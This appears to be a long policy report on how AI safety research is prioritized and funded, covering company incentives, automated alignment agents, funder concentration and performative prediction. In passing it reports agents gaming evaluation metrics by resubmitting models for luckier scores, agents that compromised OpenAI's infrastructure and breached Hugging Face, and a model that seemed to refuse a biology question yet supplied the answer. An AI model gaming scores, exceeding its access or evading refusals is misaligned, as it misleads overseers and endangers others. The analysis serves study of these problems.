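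A company's ranking of research projects depends on whose benefits it counts. Suppose three projects cost the same and have the chances of success given earlier for the fund's projects. Reliability work would earn the company $5 million if it succeeded and do nothing for outsiders. The hiring study would save the company $1 million in lawsuits and rejected applicants $8 million. The interpretability project would be worth $2 million to the company and $40 million to everyone else. Each figure in the table is the chance of success multiplied by the benefits counted.

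| Project | Company's benefit only | Company pays for half the harm to outsiders | Everyone's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reliability (60%) | $3.0m | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Biased hiring tools (70%) | $0.7m | $3.5m | $6.3m |
| Interpretability (20%) | $0.4m | $4.4m | $8.4m |

If a law made the company pay for half the harm, ranking the three projects by the company's benefit would give the same order as ranking them by everyone's benefit, with no change to the prioritizer. Such a law would work better for discrimination than for catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and after a large enough disaster there might be no court to order the payment.

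### What companies have published

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share.

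By that count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies neglected what happens after release, and that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. This broadly agrees with earlier work, including Delaney and colleagues' 2024 review of company safety research, which covered only technical work done before release.

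Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risky uses and effects. These words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The table gives some of the counts, with the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers in brackets.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (16) | 28 (8) |
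| Medical uses | 9 (6) | 53 (15) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (5) | 53 (15) |
| Finance | 9 (6) | 36 (10) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 (4) | 16 (4) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 (3) | 16 (4) |

The rates fit fairly well with the idea that companies' research choices overlap with profit. Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but about misinformation at only about a third of the universities' rate. Every customer wants accuracy, while misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't customers. The medical figures fit less well, since hospitals are customers too, but universities may just have more doctors to work with.

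The evidence for a commercial motive is indirect. A keyword search of published papers misses work that makes medical advice safer without mentioning medicine, as well as research that companies keep private. Universities also published little on most of these subjects, perhaps because companies hold the records of how people use deployed models. Besides commercial motives, Strauss and colleagues blame concern about existential risk, which they think drew companies towards dangers inside the model and away from its everyday use. Someone who puts catastrophic risk first could accept all their counts and still consider the companies' priorities sensible.

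The companies' choices also influence prioritizers that others build. The companies wrote 30% of the papers in the comparison but received 60% of the citations, so a system trained to predict citations, as Scientific Judge was, would learn a good deal about which subjects suit companies.

### Research that companies have automated

Anthropic has automated part of the search for alignment methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to reduce in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure at once and could read each other's results. An agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained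 model on three to five benchmarks, using the formula

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

and combined the shares with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If it made no progress on one benchmark, it would score zero.

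The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, however much safer the model became. A company would want this kind of limit in its metric. The limit also has a scientific purpose, because a model that refuses every request would pass many safety tests.

The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had not seen. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, this data closed 65% of the measured safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version.

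Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all of them the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting from a human idea did not change how well the agents did. That result doesn't show that agents could also choose which failures to work on.

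The ten failures are not all narrowly commercial concerns. Customers would pay to remove invented facts, false confidence and prompt injection, and jailbreaks can bring liability. But the list also includes social bias and privacy violations, which often harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers, and deception and power seeking, which matter most to people worried about losing control of AI. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model might plausibly show. A company can fix all ten in a model it still intends to sell, and no agent had the task of finding out whether a release should be delayed.

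OpenAI's November 2026 figures cover its research as a whole. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the coding agents' estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the figures don't isolate how much the agents improved.

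Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Much of the revenue comes from serving models, so automation hasn't simply helped most with whatever earns money.

The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day at list prices, and a 90th-percentile researcher's agents used $23,000. A company that spends this much has a reason to rank the agents' tasks carefully. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement. They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

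### Whether automation favours problems with a score

Agents need a score to improve, so problems with a benchmark have an advantage. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it trains on, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If agents and people made the same progress in an hour, a problem that only people could work on would have to be about 37 times as valuable to rank equally by value per dollar. Agents probably make less progress per hour than people on most problems, but they could make much less and still produce more per dollar.

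Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, which leaves agents with nothing to work towards. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly finds that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research.

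A score can also mislead people about the problem it is meant to represent. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated projects by the alignment team at Arcadia Impact. In one, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent part of its time gaming the metric. In another, the metric reached its maximum almost at once, so it could no longer distinguish better methods from worse ones. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, and none of these became a reported result. The overconfident safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues warn about would be worse, and could arise even if no agent intended to deceive anyone.

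A good reply is that cheap agents free people to work on problems agents can't do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their team at Anthropic has far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. If agents took over the well-specified problems, these researchers could spend more time on vague ones. A prioritizer would support this shift if it ranked work for agents and work for people separately, but would hinder it if it ranked both in one list by value per dollar.

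Outsiders can also use the preference for scores. Social bias was among Anthropic's ten failures partly because public benchmarks for it existed, and the agents closed 60% of the gap. Researchers who want companies to work on a neglected harm may therefore achieve more by building a good test for it than by arguing that it matters. This works only for harms that a test can measure, and a company still has to choose to run the test.

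### Company money for outside research

Companies also pay for safety research elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. According to Manifund, the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, alongside charitable funders such as Schmidt Sciences. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also funds the field.

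Pooling the money somewhat reduces each company's influence over the project it pays for. A researcher who finds a fault in one backer's model still has several other backers and a public body behind the grant. But nobody has published how much each backer gave. If one company supplied £20 million, the fund could hardly afford to lose it, while a company that gave £500,000 would have little power. Government priorities also affect the grants, since the institute that runs the fund has said it will not focus on bias. The hiring study would probably not get a grant, even if every company backing the fund wanted it to.

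Thinking Machines, an AI developer, offers outside researchers up to six months of access to its models, with support. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* lists four criteria:

- relevance to important problems in model safety
- feasibility, given the plan, resources and team
- construct validity, meaning whether a proposed test measures what it is supposed to
- simplicity and generality, meaning how easily others could use the method in different settings

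These criteria are clear enough for a language model to apply, and construct validity is a useful guard against research that improves a meaningless score. None of the four covers who would benefit, how severe the harm is or whether anyone else is working on it. The model could consider these only when judging whether research is "important", a word the company leaves undefined. The interpretability project could do well if its method worked on many models. The hiring study would have to show that it was about model safety, and it would not fit into six months if it followed rejected applicants for years. Simple, general methods are valuable to the public, and they are also the easiest for a developer to put into its own product.

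### Better information or a conflict of interest

Companies can argue that they are the best judges of which safety problems need work. They see before outsiders do how millions of people use their models and how the models fail in tests. Their own systems are also at risk. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in weeks of work, rose 77% between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area, and OpenAI linked it partly to another security incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face.

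Critics can accept all of this and still distrust the ranking. Strauss and colleagues argue that the organisations with the most data on deployed AI have the least incentive to study its harms in public, because detailed records could reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. A company also has commercial reasons to fix a failure that disrupts its own training, so both sides would have predicted OpenAI's response. A rise in research on a harm that did not hurt OpenAI would be better evidence for the companies' case.

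A company's expensive decisions are stronger evidence of its priorities than its statements, but only to the extent that a company interested purely in profit would not have made them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If a company that puts safety first would do this 60% of the time, and one that mainly wants to reassure investors and regulators would do it 40% of the time, the delay should raise an observer's odds that Anthropic puts safety first by half, for example from even to three to two. An observer who thinks a profit-seeking company would almost never delay should raise those odds much more.

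Statements in favour of slowing down are harder to interpret. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules just as the company was describing how AI had sped up its research. Amodei also called for a slower pace that September. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) sets his call beside Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public and METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, though a critic may see this as hypocrisy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that its figures would probably change if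 companies coordinated.

Records of computing would help to separate the two cases. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run, including its purpose and chip-hours, and publish the totals. In their example, a company that slows down cuts the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable from 66% to 20%. They think companies could cheat a basic version of the system, but that extra checks would keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of that size would hardly matter for a cut this large, but it could hide a large change in a small category such as safety, so outsiders might need to check that category separately.

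A company could test its own prioritizer by having it rank the same proposals twice, the second time with instructions to ignore any effect on sales, costs or reputation. If the order barely changed, safety and profit would overlap for most of the projects in the pool. The test would miss projects that never entered the pool, and the prioritizer might still infer the company's interests from the proposals.

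To check for selective publication, a company could give an outside body a list of its safety studies before any results came in, and the body could later compare the list with what the company published. If studies that embarrassed the company or argued for delay went unpublished more often than the rest, even after allowing for those that would help attackers or rivals, the critics would have good evidence. If they were published at the same rate, the companies' claim that they use their better information for everyone's benefit would be much easier to believe.

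## Dependence on a few philanthropic funders

Researchers who don't work for an AI company can ask foundations for money, but Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of what the main foundations give to AI safety. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of the money it has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If Coefficient adopted a research prioritizer, or if somebody trained one on its past grants, much of the field would be affected.

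### How concentrated the money is

The table shows how much the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and would give in 2026, according to Manifund figures last updated on November 1, 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
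| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Seven smaller funders | $32m | $138m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |

Coefficient's share falls from 72% to 54%, although its giving more than doubles, because the other funders are growing faster. A common measure of concentration squares each funder's share of the total and adds the results:

concentration = (share of funder 1)² + (share of funder 2)² + …

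A single funder would score 1, and ten equal funders would score 0.1. With the seven smaller funders counted separately, the score is 0.54 for 2025 and 0.33 for 2026, the same as for three equal funders.

Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. Macroscopic's $100 million includes work on animal welfare.

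Manifund describes Coefficient's $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks, which could include pandemics as well as AI. But in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving counts biosecurity separately and still expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Its narrower figure for 2025, $351 million, would lower its share only slightly, from 72% to 69%.

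Counting donors instead of organisations makes little difference either. Adding Moskovitz's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightcone Commons to Coefficient's would raise the 2026 share to 56%. Coefficient also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, so its judgement affects their money as well as its own.

Governments also fund alignment research, but nobody seems to have added up how much. The UK's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, part of it from companies and charities. AI Forge, a US government programme run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. Coefficient's $1 billion would cover almost 670 such awards. Universities also pay the salaries of some academics who work on alignment, and no list of safety funders includes that money. Universities therefore probably depend on Coefficient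 less than the table suggests, and independent nonprofits probably depend on it more.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends this role for philanthropy in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He says that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He also thinks philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument but no voting majority or paying customers behind them. Protecting future people fits that description well, and so does protecting job applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects, but Coefficient's calls for AI work concentrate on catastrophe. Coefficient helps people alive today mainly through other programmes, including about $1 billion for global health charities in 2026.

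### How a funder's priorities reach researchers

A funder can influence research before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 technical research areas. It starred eight favourites, including tests of whether AI systems could subvert human oversight and experiments on models that pretend to be aligned. It marked three others with a dagger to show that proposals would face a high bar, and encouraged applicants with several interests to avoid them. The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, so an applicant could switch to a starred topic with very little effort.

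The interpretability project that detects deception would have fit a starred area, on practical uses of a model's internal workings. The hiring study and the customer-service project would not have fit any listed area. Neither would the study of how human supervisors lose vigilance, although one unstarred area covered AI systems that trick their human raters. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside the list but gave priority to proposals within it.

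Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its call that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew and was not a list of the most important research. A prioritizer that treated the symbols as ratings of importance would misread the list. Two of the three daggered areas were conceptual work on AI risks and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Open Philanthropy accepted that every current approach might fail, which would make new ones very important. It may have set a high bar for these areas because such proposals are hard to assess, or because it had seen few good ones.

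Coefficient now starts more projects itself. Muehlhauser (2026) describes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* how Coefficient's staff identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new organisation get started. Coefficient closed one of its calls for proposals to free staff for this work. The initial idea for these projects comes from the funder, rather than from researchers responding to a call.

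Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026, combines the two. It offers founders $200,000 to more than $200 million for new AI safety organisations. The funder's *Build something important* lists ideas its grantmakers have endorsed and invites founders to propose better ones. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project automatically filters out submissions that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI, or that its systems identify as AI-generated.

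That filter is already a crude research prioritizer, since it determines which ideas a grantmaker reads. Most of its effect follows from a policy that founders can see in advance, and few people would expect Tailwind to pay for the hiring study. Borderline cases depend more on the filter's design. A group might want to study whether many smaller social harms could add up to a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh suggests. People in the field disagree about whether that counts as "directly related", and a founder whose proposal the filter removed might never learn how Coefficient had answered that question.

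At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians, led by Jacob Tsimerman, 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed is valuable if transformative AI is close, and people who know a field well may choose better than a committee. But Muehlhauser expects each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, which is more than Schmidt Sciences, one of the smaller funders, was expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

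Coefficient also affects who enters the field through its funding. In 2025 it gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety. In September 2026 it handed BlueDot its grant programme for people changing careers, along with money to support the programme.

### One large funder or several

AI safety has more than one funder, but it still depends on the largest if no one else could replace that funder's money. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. If Coefficient withdrew, replacing that money would take more than half of what SFF expected to give in 2026. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation, is larger than the expected 2026 giving of any other funder except the OpenAI Foundation and Longview.

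This dependence can influence organisations even if Coefficient never uses it. Staff may drop an idea because they expect their main funder to dislike it, and grant records would not show that they had considered it. Even good evaluators have blind spots, and applicants they misjudge need other funders to apply to. A scandal or a sudden loss of wealth at the largest funder would also hurt most of its grantees at once. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 did this on a smaller scale, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some recipients had to return grants from the FTX Future Fund.

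One organisation is also unlikely to handle grants of every size well. When grantmaking.ai gave away its $1 million in 2026, 581 projects applied. Reviewers endorsed 91 and 33 received money, so 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Coefficient has responded by paying others to make small grants, including BlueDot, which decides on its smallest ones in five days on average. This solves the problem of speed, but Coefficient and BlueDot still depend on the same donors.

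Defenders of the present arrangement point out that good grantmakers are scarce. Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to, and Muehlhauser says that having one fewer grantmaker usually delays millions of dollars in grants by another year. A new foundation might hire grantmakers away from Coefficient. It would lack a decade of experience with what past grants achieved, and it would have to coordinate with other funders to avoid paying for the same project twice.

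One reader who had evaluated applications for SFF doubted that a lack of skill was the constraint. SFF's part-time evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work. The reader argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't. The reader named five organisations, including METR, that could each use another $10 million.

Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might lack money because it wants a wider mix of funders, because its extra spending falls below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient's staff haven't had time to look at it. He also said that finding founders takes far longer than judging applications. His first reason partly supports the critics, since it suggests that some organisations Coefficient likes would prefer to depend on it less.

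The most serious objection to having many funders is that a harmful project needs only one supporter, as in the S-process. However, a good project that most funders misjudge also needs only one. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one and a 40% chance of turning down a good one, independently of the other funders.

| Number of funders | Chance that at least one backs a harmful project | Chance that all of them reject a good project |
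|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |

If equal numbers of harmful and good projects apply, adding a second funder is worthwhile as long as backing a harmful project does less than about five times the damage of missing a good one. Going from two funders to five is worthwhile only if that ratio is below about 1.2. On these invented figures, a few funders are better than one or many. Better records could provide real error rates, but it would still be a value judgement how many missed opportunities a society should accept to avoid one disaster.

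A second foundation would add little if its staff thought like the first one's, just as extra raters add little when they share assumptions. Splitting Coefficient into two equal funders would lower the concentration score for 2026 from 0.33 to 0.18 even if both made identical decisions.

### Donors' ties to AI companies

The second-largest funder on Manifund's list is the OpenAI Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that it holds 26% of OpenAI and has formal authority over the company's governance. More than 60 organisations have joined a coalition that wants the foundation's assets to serve the public. The foundation's AI programme is broader than Coefficient's calls, covering biological and cyber threats, the safety of models and the effects of AI on young people. Researchers can't apply to it for AI safety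 money.

One of its grants shows how a conflict of interest can arise. The foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million to detect disease outbreaks, and another division of SecureBio tests AI models for OpenAI and its competitors. In April 2026, before the grant was decided, that division published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous biology question but then supplied the information in another form. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets. The prospect of a grant clearly didn't stop the testers from reporting this problem, but it would be harder to detect if their assessments gradually became more lenient.

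The same question may soon arise for much of the field. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood Research helped investigate the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Redwood's $36 million grant came from Coefficient, and so mostly from a Facebook fortune. Much of the new money will come from shares in AI companies. One estimate puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at $370 billion. Spending 10% of that a year would provide $37 billion for all causes, about 20 times the 2026 total for AI safety.

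KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their shares. The company has separately pledged 5% of its shares to a fund it owns. The fund may make large donations to nonprofits, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

A donor who owns shares in an AI company may sincerely want safe AI and still lose money when research delays a product. Promising to give the shares away doesn't fully remove the conflict, because a lower share price would leave less to give. A charity that owns no shares but expects a donation from such a donor would also benefit from a high price. If the charity told a prioritizer to favour "constructive" research over research that might halt a release, it would serve that financial interest, perhaps without anyone intending it.

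TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when the case for it was stronger. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), considers an 80% fall in leading labs' value or revenue within two years. If the OpenAI Foundation's giving fell by as much and nothing else changed, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would rise from 54% to 61%. But Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, also have a lot invested in AI, in which case Coefficient and SFF would shrink too. One person he consulted thought this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less then.

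Coefficient has tried to limit one conflict of interest. It expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies by the end of 2027. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that Coefficient will by default donate any resulting shares to that charity, which pays for mosquito nets. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would then profit if Coefficient's policy work helped those companies. This safeguard covers new investments but not shares in AI companies that donors already own.

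The Astralis Foundation goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. It has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and aimed to reach about $100 million in 2026. A fund can therefore grow fairly large under this rule, but it would still have to check what else its donors own.

### Whether funding has changed the research agenda

No published study appears to have measured how much philanthropic money has changed what alignment researchers work on. About 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants by value went to AI, and many of its earlier grantees had recently moved towards AI. They may have moved to attract funding, or they and the funder may both have been responding to progress in AI.

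In Silva's count of conference papers, very few safety papers were mainly about the dangers that concern Coefficient most, which suggests that the influence had limits. However, researchers at the nonprofits Coefficient supports often publish elsewhere.

Researchers could test for influence by checking whether the number of papers on the topics starred in 2025 grew faster after the call than the number on unstarred topics. A difference wouldn't prove that the stars caused it, because Open Philanthropy may have starred topics that were already becoming popular. A stronger test, which only Coefficient has the files to run, would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the second group did the same research with other money, Coefficient had little effect on their choice of topic.

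### What a system would learn from past grants

Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so it has a strong reason to automate part of its evaluation. Past grants would be the obvious training data, but what a system learned from them would depend on how developers weighted them. Manifund's bulletin gives grant counts for five funders active in 2025. Coefficient made 232 of the 511 grants (45%) but supplied 89% of the money. A system that weighted every grant equally would reflect several funders' tastes, while one that weighted grants by size would mostly reflect Coefficient's.

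Counting each grant equally would cause a different problem with data from 2026. BlueDot had made more than 1,200 grants by November, most of them small, whereas Coefficient's public database listed 88. The system would mainly learn which projects BlueDot considers worth a few thousand dollars, which is a poor guide to who should receive $10 million.

The public records also leave out some of the largest decisions. On November 1, Coefficient's database did not include the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. These grants total at least $240 million, compared with the $287 million the database listed for the year so far. If an outsider trained a system on the database, the training data would leave out some of Coefficient's boldest choices.

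Rejected and unfunded projects would be even harder to interpret. By Muehlhauser's account, a strong organisation may go without a grant because nobody has had time to investigate it. A system that treated every unfunded project as bad would mark some down only because staff hadn't had time to assess them. Coefficient could avoid this by recording why it didn't fund each project and training the system only on projects that somebody had assessed.

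Other funders might also adopt the system, since it would be cheap and would come from the most experienced grantmakers in the field. If Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis adopted it and followed its rankings, the share of 2026 money that depended on Coefficient's judgement would rise from 54% to 76%, although the concentration score for money would stay at 0.33. Developers could instead train a separate model on each funder's decisions and show where the models disagree. For example, the hiring study might rank low with a model of Coefficient and high with a model of SFF's Fairness Track, which would at least show its researchers where to apply.

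## How rankings change the research they rank

When researchers learn which topics a prioritizer ranks highly, some of them will change what they work on. Their choices then affect the papers, citations and grants that developers use to train the next version, so a prioritizer can help cause the outcomes it was built to predict.

### Predictions that influence their own accuracy

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, so the visitor becomes more likely to watch it and the prediction becomes more likely to come true. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up, which makes the prediction false.

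Khosrowi points out that researchers may follow a ranking's recommendation, or may avoid it in the hope of facing less competition and publishing first. He doesn't treat this influence as a fault, since a recommendation that changed nobody's plans would be useless.

He objects to judging a system by its accuracy once people use it. Developers usually test a system on research that nobody chose because of its predictions, so accuracy on that test shows that the system has learned something about the subject or about how researchers pick topics. Once researchers follow the ranking, accuracy also measures how closely they follow it. A system could pick one of two equally promising topics at random and predict that it will become the leading one. If funders then put their money into that topic, more people will work on it and cite each other, and the prediction will come true, as it would have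 for the other topic.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two sources of accuracy, which they call learning and steering. In simplified form:

error in use = error if nobody reacted + change in error caused by the reaction

If a fund's system would rank 35% of pairs of projects wrongly when its rankings are secret but only 20% wrongly when they are public, the rankings' influence on the results accounts for 15 percentage points of the system's apparent accuracy. The fund could estimate both error rates by keeping the predictions for a random sample of pairs secret until the results are in.

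Retraining on newer data doesn't solve the problem. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which set out the formal theory, proves that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the system and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. The final system is the one that best fits the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because those data give no reason to change the system, even if a different one would have led to better results.

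### How a small lead grows

A simple invented model shows how far this could go. Researchers divide their work between topics A and B, and each topic's share next year is proportional to its present share raised to the power 1.5:

A's next share = A^1.5 / (A^1.5 + B^1.5)

An exponent of 1 leaves the shares unchanged. With an exponent above 1, the more popular topic attracts more than its share of new work, perhaps because a ranking trained on citations favours it and funders follow the ranking. The table shows A's share under this rule and three variations.

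| Rule | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 1.5 | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Exponent of 1.5, with a fifth of all work reserved and split equally | 60% | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Exponent of 0.8, because researchers avoid the crowded topic | 60% | 58% | 56% | 55% |
| Exponent of 2, because funders follow the ranking more strictly | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Reserving a fifth of the work for exploration slows A's growth, which then stops at about 84%. Reserving more than a third would bring the topics back towards equal shares. Frequent retraining would speed up the growth, and so would AI agents that finish experiments in hours instead of months.

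The outcome in this model doesn't depend on which topic is better. If B had started with 60%, B would have won, and a system that predicted the leader's success every year would have been right in either case. Small topics also disappear faster than large ones grow. With an exponent of 1.5 and a single rival, a topic with 50 of a field's 1,000 researchers would have 12 after one year and about one after two.

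Real topics also gain and lose researchers because of what they discover, and nobody seems to have measured the exponent for a research field. The closest measurements come from AI systems that generate ideas. In *REI*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements to software such as recommender systems, and rewarded it using a second model, the verifier, that predicted which proposals would work. The proposals narrowed more when the verifier was more accurate. The most common family of methods made up 49% of proposals with the least accurate of three verifiers, 59% with the middle one and 63% with the most accurate.

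The narrowing was also hard to see. Measures of variety in wording changed by only 2% to 8% during training, while measures of variety in methods changed by 18% to 29%. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes the same pattern in an automated research loop, where five late edits to a training program changed different lines of code but all adjusted the optimizer or the training schedule.

Anthropic's agents for reducing alignment failures converged too. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for power seeking used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of this convergence came from useful learning, because on two other failures the agents switched methods once a different one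 scored better. They could switch this way only because they had a benchmark for comparing the methods.

### When many institutions make the same mistake

A researcher whom one funder misjudges can apply to another, but this helps less if both funders use the same model. Using different models may not help much, because they can make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

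The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which ranked job applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were probably unsuitable, so the gap overstates the harm. Funders that screened proposals this way would also have difficulty measuring the harm, since nobody would find out which rejected proposals were good.

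*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation r, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

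The three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even a hundred such models would be worth only 1.3. Three people whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

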